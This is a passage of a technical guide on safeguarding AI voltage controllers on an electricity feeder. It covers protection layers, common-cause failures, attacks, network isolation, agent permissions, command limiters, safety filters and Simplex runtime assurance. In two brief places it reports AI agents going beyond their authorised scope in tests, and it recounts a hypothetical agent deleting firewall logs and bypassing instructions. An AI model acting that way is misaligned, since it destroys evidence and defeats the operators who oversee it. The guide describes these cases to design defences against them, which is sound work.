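In this hypothetical example, the controller sends one command a year that would damage customers' equipment if nothing stopped it. The company accepts such damage at most once in 10,000 years and plans three safeguards.

The command limiter is a non-AI device that sits between the controller and the inverters and blocks or alters unsafe commands. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01. An overvoltage relay at the far end of the line, also with a PFD of 0.01, disconnects the solar plants if the voltage stays too high for a few seconds. The company has to add this relay because the existing one at the head of the feeder detects only high current. If both devices fail, an operator can disconnect the plants remotely, with an assumed PFD of 0.1. Switching off the controller would not be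 enough on a sunny afternoon, because the solar plants would still push the voltage to 1.07 pu.

With all three layers working independently, the frequency of damage is

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year,

or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times better than the target. The two devices alone would give exactly 1 in 10,000, so the operator provides the whole margin. That is an uncomfortable place to rely on a person, since human reliability is the least certain of the three figures.

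The starting figure of one harmful command a year is just as doubtful. The controller issues about 3.15 million settings a year, so the figure implies an error rate of about 1 in 3 million, which nobody could know before the controller had run for years. Errors would also tend to cluster, because a controller that issues a wrong setting in some situation will probably issue another 10 seconds later. It makes more sense to count harmful episodes than single commands, and to repeat the calculation with several rates.

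The company also needs to check the target against the number of feeders it operates. If it has 1,000 such feeders, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage a year, it can expect damage on one of them about once every 10 years. One faulty software update could also affect all 1,000 on the same day, a risk that the calculation for a single feeder does not show.

### Shared causes of failure

Suppose the controller and the limiter read the same voltage sensor, and the sensor reads low. The controller raises the reactive power, and the limiter checks the command against the same false reading and allows it. However well the limiter is built, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 for this failure.

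| Situation | Limiter | Relay | Operator | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Limiter shares the AI's faulty sensor | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Operator also lacks time to act | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Relay also uses the faulty sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 a year |

The second case misses the target by a factor of 10 and the third by a factor of 100. In the last case, the company has paid for three safeguards but has no protection.

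These figures pessimistically assume that every harmful command comes from the faulty sensor. If only one in ten did, the frequency of damage would be 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 10,000 a year. The feeder would still narrowly miss its target, and the sensor would account for more than 90 per cent of the risk. Giving the limiter a separate sensor would therefore help far more than improving its electronics.

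Duplicating a device adds less protection than it seems to, because some failures affect both copies. Two identical relays, either of which can disconnect the plants, might each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. If they failed independently, their combined PFD would be 0.0001. If 5 per cent of failures affected both, perhaps because a technician entered the same wrong setting twice, the combined PFD would be about 0.0006, six times higher. Engineers call this percentage the beta factor. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 will introduce requirements on common-cause failures in an annex to its second part.

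To find shared causes of failure, the team should compare each device's sensors, power supplies, communication links, clocks, software libraries and maintenance staff. They should also compare the models of the line, which are easy to overlook. If engineers calculated the limiter's limits from the same incorrect model that they used to train the controller, the controller could choose a dangerous setting and the limiter could allow it, even with separate sensors.

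TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, which can mean different development teams, training data, hardware or sensing methods. Two neural networks that learned from the same data may well fail together. According to the report, a company that claims otherwise should support this with testing and simulation. For the example feeder, a conventional voltage relay with its own instrument transformer is much easier to justify than a second network.

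Staff can also check AI outputs against independent information. CISA and its partners recommend training them to do this with alternative sensors, such as separate voltage readings. An operator who sees only the controller's own measurements has nothing to compare them with, so the operator should not be counted as a safeguard against a sensor fault.

### Frequent demands

The simple multiplication works when demands are rare. IEC 61508 sets the limit at one demand a year, and a learned controller could easily cause more.

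Suppose that the controller sends a harmful command every week and that the limiter develops a hidden fault once in 50 years. The limiter stops every harmful command until the fault develops, and the next one then gets through within days and reveals the fault. Multiplying 52 demands a year by a PFD of 0.01 overestimates how often harmful commands get through, giving about once every two years, because that PFD assumes that a fault stays hidden for six months on average, until the annual test.

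The useful measure for a safeguard with frequent demands is therefore how often it fails dangerously. One dangerous failure in 50 years is about 2.3 per million hours, which falls in SIL 1 in the right-hand column of the SIL table. If the company repairs the limiter as soon as a harmful command gets through, the relay faces only about 0.02 such commands a year, or one in 50 years, so its PFD still applies. If the relay and operator are independent, the frequency of damage is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 a year, or once in 50,000 years.

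That result covers only breakdowns. If a programming error makes the limiter accept one kind of dangerous command, the limiter passes it every time, starting on the day of installation. The annual test won't find the error unless it includes that kind of command.

### Deliberate attacks

Multiplying the probabilities is even less reliable against an attacker. A PFD of 0.01 describes how often a safeguard is out of order by chance, but an attacker does not have to wait for a chance failure. If the limiter and the relay accept new settings over the same network with the same password, one stolen password can disable both. The attacker could then defeat the third layer by putting false readings on the operator's screen. The calculated 1 in 100,000 does not account for such an attack.

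A company cannot easily estimate how many attacks to expect, because the number depends on who wants to attack and what access they have, and it can change suddenly. IEC states that, outside the hazard and risk analysis, the IEC 61508 series contains no requirements for malicious action, and it refers companies to separate security standards. According to BSI, the TS 22440 series will discuss in general terms how security threats affect the safety of AI.

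The team can record what an attacker would need to disable each safeguard, rather than a probability. This might be a password, access to a particular network or a visit to the substation. The team can then look for a single step that defeats several safeguards. On the example feeder, the overvoltage relay should have its own sensor and accept new settings only from a technician on site. An attacker who controlled the entire control-room network could still raise the voltage and cause needless trips, but could not switch off the relay.

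### Matching the safeguards to the failures

IEC 61508 puts safer design ahead of protective devices, and protective devices ahead of information for users. The company should therefore try to make the harmful command impossible before it buys anything to catch it. On the sunny afternoon in the earlier example, a wrong command to supply 2 Mvar could push the voltage to 1.11 pu. If the inverters could only absorb reactive power, the worst setting would leave the voltage at 1.07 pu, which is still too high but much less dangerous. However, the inverters could then no longer raise a low voltage in the evening.

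Where design cannot remove a hazard, the team needs a safeguard suited to the specific failure. No safeguard in the table below covers every failure, and several that work well against one are useless against another.

| Failure | Can stop it | Cannot stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting in unfamiliar conditions | Command limiter, overvoltage relay | Relay that detects only high current | Limiter also blocks some useful settings |
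| Gradual drift | Monitoring against measured results, followed by fallback or retraining | Tests made before installation | Staff time, false alarms |
| Voltage sensor reads low | Relay with its own sensor, comparison with other meters | Limiter or operator relying on the same sensor | Extra sensor, trips when a healthy line has one bad meter |
| Link fails and an old setting stays in place | Timer in each inverter that drops settings nobody renews | Limiter at the controller's end, which sees no new command | Lost voltage control during short interruptions |
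| Voltage swings although each setting is permitted | Limit on the speed of changes, monitor that counts reversals | Fixed upper and lower limits | Slower response to passing clouds |
| Inverters keep a disconnected section live | Inverters' own detection of an isolated section | Voltage limits, if the voltage looks normal | Needless disconnection during faults elsewhere |
| Language model invents or omits a fact | Check against the original data by a person or conventional calculation | Asking the model again | Time, possibly more than the model saves |
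| Attacker alters the model or its training data | Limiter and relay that the attacker cannot reach | Test results from the original model | Slower, more controlled updates |
| Attacker controls the AI and the limiter | Relay whose settings only a technician on site can change | Any safeguard with the same remote access | Site visits for every change |

Staff may bypass a safeguard that interferes too often. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, needless downtime or safety incidents. Safeguards without AI can have the same effects if engineers set them too tightly.

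Tight limits can also remove the reason for using AI. TR 5469 warns that simple limits may restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter. If the limiter on the example feeder allowed only 0.2 of the available 2 Mvar, the controller could shift the voltage by at most 0.004 pu. The company would have to maintain a neural network for almost no gain over a fixed curve.

The way relays are combined also involves a trade-off between dangerous failures and needless trips. If either of two relays can disconnect the plants, dangerous failures become rarer but needless trips roughly double. If both relays have to agree, needless trips become rare but the PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. A common compromise is to use three relays and act when any two agree. This gives very few needless trips and a PFD of about 0.0003, before counting failures with a shared cause, but it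 requires buying, testing and maintaining three devices.

A trip can itself cause harm. Disconnecting the solar plants on a sunny afternoon loses some energy but brings the voltage down safely. In the evening, the battery may be holding the voltage up, and disconnecting it after a false alarm could drop the voltage at the far end below 0.95 pu. The team should therefore repeat the calculation with the needless trip as the starting event, and may find that the battery needs a different response than the solar plants do.

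## Isolating the AI from control networks

An attacker who takes over an AI component controls its outputs and can use its network connections. If the example feeder's controller could change the limiter's settings, a single break-in would compromise both. A company therefore has to decide where on its network the AI runs, which devices it can contact and what it may send them. In tests during 2026, AI agents went beyond their authorised scope, so these boundaries must not depend on the model obeying them.

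### Zones, conduits and the network perimeter

IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems, divides a network into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled path for communication between zones. Engineers list the traffic that each conduit may carry, and a firewall or similar device blocks the rest.

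Engineers also give each zone a target security level from 1, which covers accidental misuse, to 4, which covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels describe the threat a zone should withstand. They are not failure rates, so a company cannot use them in a layer-of-protection calculation as it would a PFD.

*CI Fortify* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, recommends grouping systems by how critical they are and how exposed they are to attack. On that basis, the AI and the limiter belong in separate zones even though they handle the same commands, because the company has much more reason to trust the limiter than the AI. The table lists illustrative conduits for the example feeder.

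| From | To | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage meters | AI controller | Readings |
| AI controller | Command limiter | Four reactive-power settings, one for each solar plant and one for the battery |
| Command limiter | Inverters | Settings that the limiter has accepted |
| Control room | AI controller | On and off |
| Any network | Overvoltage relay | None (a technician changes settings on site) |

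NERC's cyber-security standard CIP-005 requires power companies on the North American grid to put an electronic security perimeter around networked control systems. Traffic may cross the perimeter only at identified access points, where the company permits specific connections for a stated reason and denies everything else by default. Anyone who logs in from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways. The company must also be able to find and cut off a supplier's remote session.

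A perimeter does little to stop an AI that misbehaves inside it. CIP-015, which covers the more important of these systems, requires companies to monitor traffic within the perimeter, detect and evaluate unusual activity, and protect the records from tampering. Such monitoring would be fairly easy on the example feeder, where the controller has only three permitted conduits and any attempt to contact another device would stand out. NERC's standards cover the high-voltage bulk power system, so they normally don't apply to a 12.47 kV line, but they are a sensible starting point for its design.

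### What a compromised AI could reach

The table lists four places where an AI component can run, from least to most exposed. In each place, an attacker could reach everything they could in the one listed above it, and more.

| Placement | Suitable use | What an attacker who controls the AI could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside OT, on exported data | Forecasts, maintenance planning | The exported data, and staff who act on the AI's advice |
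| Buffer zone between the business network and OT | Advice that needs recent readings | Other servers in the buffer zone, some of which connect to OT |
| Inside OT with read access | Fault detection, advice to operators | OT devices that accept commands without checking the sender |
| Inside OT with write access | Closed-loop control | Equipment that the AI has permission to control |

When the AI runs outside OT, the main risk is that information will be exposed. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more precise attack. They prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams, which remain useful to an attacker for a long time. A model that forecasts voltage does not need the relay settings, so the company should leave them out of the data it exports.

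A buffer zone, also called a demilitarised zone, is a small network that separates OT from the business network. It often contains jump hosts, the hardened computers through which staff and suppliers log in to OT. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) also recommends putting a server there to pass security-software updates into OT. An attacker who took over an AI on the same network as these machines would be one step from OT. The AI therefore needs its own compartment in the buffer zone, with no route to the jump hosts or the update server.

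Even if an AI model inside an OT network only reads data, an attacker who takes over its computer may be able to send control commands. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. In Modbus, a widely used control protocol from 1979, a request to read a value and a command to change it differ mainly in a numeric code, and a basic device accepts either from any computer that can reach it. CrashOverride, the malware that attackers used to cut power in part of Kyiv in 2016, opened breakers with ordinary control commands.

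The company can enforce read-only access in the network instead of relying on the software. A network tap copies passing traffic to the AI and gives it no way to send traffic back. If the AI has to request its data, a firewall that parses the protocol can pass read requests and block commands.

An attacker with write access can send harmful commands in the right format and from the right address, so a firewall would not block them. If the controller supports separate read and write permissions for each data point, as some do, the company can still restrict which values the AI may change. The example feeder's controller would have permission to write four values. An attacker could not use it to open a breaker or change the battery's charging, but could use those four values to push the voltage towards 1.11 pu if the limiter and relay failed.

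A company should put the AI in the least exposed place where it can do its job. Reviewing next-day outage requests, as CAISO's tool does, requires no connection to a breaker.

### One-way gateways and brokers

A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data leave a network and physically prevents anything from coming back. A typical design has a light transmitter on the OT side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side. A firewall can enforce the same rule in software, but a configuration mistake or a stolen administrator's password can undo it.

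The drawback is that the gateway blocks the receiver's acknowledgements, which much network software requires for each message, so the sender cannot detect whether a reading arrived. Designers usually number the messages so that the receiver can detect gaps, and they may send important data more than once.

Brokered transfer is more flexible. Equipment in OT pushes data to an intermediate server, the broker, and the AI collects it there, so the AI never connects to OT directly. CISA and its partners prefer push-based or brokered transfer because neither gives the AI a lasting connection into OT. For data that goes to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are temporary stores with a record of what passes through.

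An attacker who found a flaw in the broker's software might be able to reach OT through it. Putting a one-way gateway between OT and the broker removes that route but adds another device to maintain.

### One voltage reading out and one setting back in

Suppose the example feeder's controller runs in its own zone beside the control room. On a sunny afternoon, a passing cloud lowers the voltage at the far end from 1.03 to 1.02 pu, or 12.72 kV. The steps and figures are illustrative.

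1. The meter at the far end measures the voltage and sends the reading, with the time and a sequence number, to a collector in the substation.
2. The collector pushes the reading through a one-way gateway to a broker in the AI's zone, which logs it.
3. The controller collects the reading and calculates that one solar plant should absorb 0.5 Mvar instead of 0.6.
4. The controller adds the time, a sequence number and a digital signature to this setting (engineers also call it a set-point) and sends it to the limiter through a separate conduit.
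5. The limiter verifies the signature, rejects the setting if it is more than 10 seconds old, and checks that it is safe.
6. The limiter approves the setting and passes it to the plant's inverters, which raises the voltage by about 0.002 pu.

Closed-loop control needs traffic in both directions, so a strictly one-way design cannot support it. If the gateway only sends data out of the control network, an AI controller outside that network can calculate settings but not deliver them. If the gateway is reversed, the controller can deliver settings but has no readings to base them on.

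The company could add a second one-way gateway to carry the AI's settings into the control network, but an attacker who controlled the AI could then send harmful settings through it. This arrangement is still safer than an ordinary two-way connection if the inward gateway accepts only short messages in a fixed format, because such messages cannot carry a remote login or a new program.

A person can also provide the return path by reading the AI's advice on one screen and entering it on another. That works for a few decisions a day but not for 8,640. The company could instead give the AI a slower task, such as proposing a new voltage curve for the inverters each season for an engineer to check and install. The inverters would no longer coordinate with each other, but the company could keep the AI entirely outside OT.

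### Zero trust and the AI's own identity

The limiter's signature check is an example of zero trust, a security approach in which no device is trusted just because it is on the internal network. Each user or device has to prove its identity, and designers assume an attacker is already inside. CISA and four other US departments and agencies adapted the approach to OT in April 2026. They consider applying the version used on office networks unchanged neither reasonable nor feasible, because even a routine security scan can take an old device offline.

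Signing commands generally takes priority over encrypting them. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody altered it, while encryption hides its content and may add delay. Signing also causes fewer failures, because equipment can still read an unencrypted message after the sender's certificate has expired. Whether it should act on that message depends on the equipment. The example feeder's limiter can safely reject a setting signed with an expired certificate, since the feeder can run without its AI, but a company might let a breaker accept an operator's emergency command in the same situation.

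The US agencies also advise companies to keep the login systems for IT and OT separate. They cite Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has stolen credentials from IT networks and that US authorities link to the Chinese state. If the two networks share accounts, an attacker can use stolen IT credentials to enter OT. An AI service that logs in to both networks with one account would recreate this weakness.

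The most detailed official advice on AI agents built on language models is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote mainly for IT. It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, the minimum permissions for its task and short-lived credentials for sensitive actions. An agent should not be able to extend its own permissions, and the system should check them at every request, because a permission that was valid at start-up may no longer be valid when the agent uses it.

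The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs, destroying evidence. An instruction to leave the logs alone might not have helped, because the agencies warn that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal. Removing the agent's permission to change logs would have prevented the deletion even if the agent ignored its instructions.

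They also suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". On the example feeder, one identity could collect readings and another could sign settings. This helps only if the two roles run on separate computers, since an attacker who takes over a computer with both keys gains both. CISA and its partners add that logs should distinguish the AI from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which sent a setting.

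Some of this advice conflicts with the needs of OT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that authorises every request. If the example feeder depended on such a service, voltage control would stop within seconds of the service failing. CISA and the other US agencies want each OT zone to work on its own, which suggests storing the permissions in the limiter and updating them centrally.

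Even with these measures, the six agencies advise using language-model agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Running for months without outside connections

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, a planning programme that asks operators to prepare for a crisis in which they cannot trust telecommunications, the internet or their suppliers, and attackers already have a foothold in OT. Essential services should be able to continue in isolation for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Australia has set a target of three months of complete disconnection, as iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reported.

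In joint advice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners distinguish physical separation from isolation. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a network and keep operating, and a company needs physical separation before it can physically isolate a network. The agencies warn about services that OT often shares with the office, including logins, data storage, backups and clocks.

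Losing a shared time source could disable the example feeder's controller without any obvious fault. Suppose the controller's computer normally corrects its clock over the office network and, once isolated, loses 1.7 seconds a day. After six days, the clock would be more than 10 seconds slow, and the limiter would reject every new setting as out of date. The company could prevent this with a time source inside OT that serves both the computer and the limiter.

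The agencies also describe a fictitious transmission company that disconnects in five steps, with triggers it sets in advance. The right-hand column below applies those steps to AI.

| Step | What the company cuts | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Suppliers can no longer repair a model from outside |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from company premises | Office staff can no longer adjust it |
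| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | AI in the cloud, office or buffer zone receives no new data |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other companies' OT | Models lose data about neighbouring networks |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Only AI that runs entirely inside OT can continue |

A cloud-hosted controller stops being useful at step 3, because it can neither receive readings nor deliver settings. On the example feeder, the inverters would drop the last setting after 30 seconds and switch to their fallback. Cutting only the path for readings could be worse, because the controller might keep sending new settings based on old voltages. The company should therefore cut both paths together, and the controller should stop when its readings are out of date.

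AI on the company's own premises may also need the internet. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices with built-in AI need a connection to function. They advise companies to ask suppliers whether a product can work without one and to make sure operators can turn off its AI features. Other connections to look for are those used to download weather forecasts or check licences.

Even AI that needs no outside connection becomes harder to trust during a long isolation. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) lists missed security updates and reduced outside visibility among the risks that remain during isolation. If the isolation lasted three months, from early spring to midsummer, the example feeder could also have much more solar power by the end, and the AI would not have been retrained for it.

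The company may do better to switch the AI off. The joint advice defines vital systems as the minimum needed to deliver a critical service, and the example feeder can run without the AI, on the inverters' fixed curve. If the earlier figures of 60 and 9 hours a year outside the voltage limits were spread evenly, three months would bring 15 hours with the curve and about 2 with the learned controller. The 13 extra hours seem acceptable because the company would not have to defend and maintain a neural network during a crisis.

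Full physical isolation may be impossible for sites that are far apart. The solar plants on the example feeder might depend on a mobile network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to treat every such link as hostile and to encrypt it with a dedicated device rather than with the encryption built into OT equipment. The company would also need a plan in case it loses the link completely.

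Disconnecting does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often move through trusted connections or stolen credentials well before anyone responds to a crisis. He said isolation is therefore not enough without controls inside the network. His company sells such controls, but CISA also assumes an intruder in OT in its planning scenario.

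### Harm that passes through the boundary

Isolation restricts where data can go but does not show whether the data are correct. An AI outside OT can still give bad advice, and an operator who accepts it will carry the error into the control network.

Poisoned data can cross the same way. If an attacker falsifies the example feeder's voltage readings before they reach the one-way gateway, the gateway will still deliver them. The company may later train a new model on the falsified readings and install it inside OT. Comparing the readings with those from an independent meter could reveal the manipulation, which a stricter gateway could not detect.

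Updates are the hardest case because the company deliberately lets them in. According to CISA, attackers have gained access to networks by compromising trusted suppliers' software updates. Suppliers can also make mistakes. A valid signature proves where an update came from but not that it works. An isolated site may receive its updates on a USB stick, which can carry malware past every gateway. After testing an update offline, the company can install it on one feeder first, so that a fault does not reach every feeder at once, and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

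## Limiting the commands the AI can give

Network boundaries restrict which devices an AI controller can contact, but the controller can still send a harmful setting in the correct format over a permitted path. A command limiter checks each setting on that path against fixed rules or a model of the line. More elaborate limiters restrict the AI less but depend on more information being correct.

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller individually and that manufacturers may refuse to share their algorithms. A limiter avoids both problems because it checks the AI's commands and requires no information about how the AI chose them.

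### Fixed bounds, rate limits and interlocks

A fixed bound is the highest or lowest value the limiter accepts. On the example feeder, whose figures are all illustrative, the bounds might be 0.6 Mvar in either direction for each of the three solar plants and 0.2 Mvar for the battery, 2 Mvar in total. The limiter can trim a request for 0.65 Mvar to 0.6 Mvar, but it should reject a request for 600 Mvar. Such a large number probably means someone has confused kilovars with megavars, and trimming it would send the plant to full reactive output because of a mistaken request.

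Bounds do not change with conditions on the line. On the sunny afternoon described earlier, four settings within their bounds could still push the voltage from 1.03 towards 1.11 pu.

A rate limit caps how far a setting may move in one step. If each of the four devices may change by at most 0.1 Mvar every 10 seconds, together they can move the voltage by about 0.008 pu per step. If the controller began raising every setting by the maximum, the voltage would climb from 1.03 to 1.038, 1.046 and 1.054 pu, crossing the voltage limit on the third command, 20 seconds after the first. That is enough time for an automatic device to react, but hardly enough for a person. However, the rate limit also slows the response to passing clouds, because a useful correction of 0.02 pu takes three commands instead of one.

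An interlock blocks a command while some condition holds. The feeder's hazard analysis suggests that the limiter could block commands to raise reactive power while the line is near its current limit, while the breaker at the head of the feeder is open, or for some seconds after the transformer changes step. Each interlock relies on a status signal, so engineers have to decide what happens when that signal is lost. Treating a missing breaker signal as "open" is the cautious choice, but it means that a broken communication link disables voltage control on a healthy line.

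Engineers can test each of these rules directly, which is a good reason to keep them even when the company adds a more sophisticated check.

### Checking each action with a power-flow calculation

A power-flow calculation finds the voltages and currents throughout a network from the generation, the demand and the equipment settings. A limiter can run one for each proposed action:

1. It loads the latest measurements and switch positions into a model of the line.
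2. It replaces the present settings with the ones the AI proposes.
3. It solves for the voltage at every point and the current in every section.
4. It accepts the action if all of them are within limits, and otherwise rejects it.

This calculation covers places that have no meter. The example feeder has voltage meters at only three points, and a solar plant between two of them could have a higher voltage than either. It also tests all four settings together. If the calculation finds no solution, the limiter should reject the action, because the proposed operating point may not exist.

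An ordinary power-flow calculation describes the line after it has settled, so it does not reveal voltage swings. It also shows only whether a new setting is acceptable. Rejecting the new setting leaves the old one in place, which may itself be harmful if solar output has since risen.

Belter and Głąbowski (2026) argue in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that a simulation of a telecommunications network can predict what an action would do, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it under present conditions. For a power company, this means writing the rules for accepting an action separately from the model, including a limit on how old the measurements may be.

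### Finding the nearest safe action

A safety filter replaces an unsafe request with the closest action that respects the limits. For one device, it solves this problem at each step:

minimise (u − u_AI)²

subject to V_min + m ≤ V + s × u ≤ V_max − m

u_AI is the change in reactive power that the AI requests, and u is the change that the filter sends. V is the measured voltage, s is the voltage change per unit of reactive power, and m is a safety margin. If the request already satisfies the limits, the first line has its minimum, zero, at u = u_AI, so the filter sends the request unchanged.

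Consider a solar plant at the end of a longer and weaker line than the example feeder. The reactance is about 15.5 ohms, five times the feeder's, so each 100 kvar (0.1 Mvar) raises the voltage by 0.01 pu. The voltage is 1.045 pu and the AI requests 120 kvar more, which would give 1.057 pu. With no margin, the filter requires

1.045 + 0.0001 × u ≤ 1.05

so u can be at most 50 kvar. That is the permitted value closest to 120, and the filter sends it. With a margin of 0.003 pu, the voltage may reach only 1.047 pu and the filter sends 20 kvar.

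With several devices, the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes to the requests. Suppose the AI requests 60 kvar from each of two plants, and the second plant affects the voltage half as much as the first. The requests would raise the voltage by 0.009 pu, but only 0.005 pu is available. Without a margin, the filter sends 28 kvar to the first plant and 44 kvar to the second. It cuts the first request by twice as much because each kilovar there has twice the effect. This minimisation is a quadratic program, and standard software solves small ones quickly.

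Separate filters on one line can allow commands that are acceptable individually but not together. If two plants at the same point each had their own filter, each filter would allow 50 kvar, and together the plants would raise the voltage to 1.055 pu. Belter and Głąbowski describe the same problem in telecommunications, where individually acceptable decisions can conflict because they affect shared resources. The power company can avoid it by using one filter for all the devices or by giving each device a fixed share of the available room.

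### When the sensitivity is wrong

The filter is reliable only if its value for s is accurate. The actual s could double if, for example, the company supplied the line from a more distant substation during maintenance, and the filter would then use the wrong value until someone updated it.

| Extra reactive power | Voltage the filter predicts | Actual voltage if the sensitivity is double |
|---|---|---|
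| 120 kvar (no filter) | 1.057 pu | 1.069 pu |
| 50 kvar (no margin) | 1.050 pu | 1.055 pu |
| 20 kvar (margin of 0.003 pu) | 1.047 pu | 1.049 pu |

The margin prevents a breach here, but it doesn't cover two errors at once. If the meter also read 0.003 pu too low, the true voltage would start at 1.048 pu and reach 1.052 pu after the 20 kvar increase. To cover both errors, the company would have to use the doubled sensitivity as well as the margin, and the filter would allow only 10 kvar.

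Repeated steps cause a different problem, voltage oscillation. After sending 20 kvar, the filter measures 1.049 pu, above its own limit of 1.047. Ten seconds later it removes the 20 kvar, and the voltage falls to 1.045. If the AI keeps requesting more, the voltage alternates between these two values indefinitely. Both values are within the legal limits, but repeated voltage swings are one of the hazards the team listed for the example feeder.

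One remedy is to let each step use only part of the remaining room before the limit. If the filter allowed half of that room, it would send 10 kvar, and the voltage would rise to 1.047 pu and stay there. A control barrier function expresses this rule mathematically. It measures the distance to the limit, and the filter lets that distance shrink only at a rate that falls towards zero as the voltage nears the limit.

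Researchers are now applying such functions to faster parts of the grid. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a filter that limits how far the frequency rises or falls after a sudden mismatch between generation and demand. In the paper's model, an ideal version keeps the frequency within its limits at all times, but it needs a central computer with a model of the network, which Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese consider impractical. They therefore approximated it with a separate filter in each inverter that uses only the local frequency and how fast it changes.

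The approximation can let the frequency go outside the limits. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese calculated bounds on the difference between the two versions, which an engineer can use to estimate how large a violation might be. The bounds depend on the filter's response time, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimate. The researchers tested the method in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-node network.

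*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) calls this kind of work preliminary because it assumes that every node has a generator and an inverter. The paper also warns that engineers have to design the frequency measurement and the filter together, since delays and estimation errors in one affect the other. It proposes another filter for the central controller, which sends generators new targets every few seconds. In the paper's simplified network model, power flows on the lines change in proportion to those targets, so a filter could keep the flows within limits much as in the voltage example.

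Inverters also need protection from excessive current. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that, for a modelled inverter, a filter can keep the current below a hard limit at all times. Under the proof's assumptions, the filter intervenes in normal control only a finite number of times and then stays off.

### The Simplex architecture

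A filter works only if some permitted action exists. When too few devices are available to bring a high voltage down, the filter's minimisation has no solution. An action that is safe now can also leave no safe action for later.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between safe and recoverable states with a ground rover. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the rover is heading for a wall 3 metres away at that speed, its state is still safe because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can stop it in time.

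The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, deals with this through runtime assurance. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. This can be a neural network.
- A baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from any recoverable state.
- A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller. If the command could make the state unrecoverable within one step, the module gives control to the baseline.

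*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a well-known example of such a backup, a fighter aircraft's automatic ground-avoidance system that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a predefined manoeuvre.

Phan and colleagues list several ways to make the check. Engineers can work out the most the state could change in one step and have the module switch whenever the system is within that distance of the edge of the recoverable region. This method is simple but cautious. The module can instead simulate one step, which suits systems that behave predictably, or calculate every state the system could reach within the step, which takes more computation.

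In the traditional design, the baseline stays in control permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control to the neural network once the system is well away from the switching boundary.

### How BC-Simplex decides when to switch

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to voltage control in microgrids, which are small networks with their own generation that can run with or without the main grid. The method, BC-Simplex, protects a microgrid against errors by a neural network that controls a solar inverter. The baseline is a droop controller, a conventional design that lowers the inverter's voltage in proportion to any rise in its reactive power, and its frequency in proportion to any rise in its active power.

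They proved the baseline safe with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in every other state. While the baseline is in control, it must also satisfy

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero, so the condition says that h cannot fall any further. A system that starts inside the region therefore never leaves it.

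A simplified voltage controller shows how such a proof works. Let h = 1.05 − V, the distance to the upper voltage limit, and suppose the baseline moves the voltage towards 1.00 pu at a rate of dV/dt = −k × (V − 1.00), where k is positive. With σ(h) = k × h, the left side of the condition becomes

k × (V − 1.00) + k × (1.05 − V) = 0.05 × k

which is always positive. The baseline in this model can never push the voltage past 1.05 pu. Realistic certificates are much longer. The ones that Damare and colleagues calculated by computer for three microgrid configurations have 41, 67 and 92 terms.

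The decision module uses the same function to predict the effect of the AI's command one control period ahead:

ĥ = h + h′ × η + h″ × η²/2 + …

where η is the length of the period, and h′ and h″ are the first and second rates of change of h. Because the module calculates only the first few terms, the prediction contains an error. Damare and colleagues work out the largest value this error can take, λ, and switch to the baseline when

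ĥ − λ ≤ 0

The module also switches if a voltage or current could leave the range for which λ is valid before the period ends.

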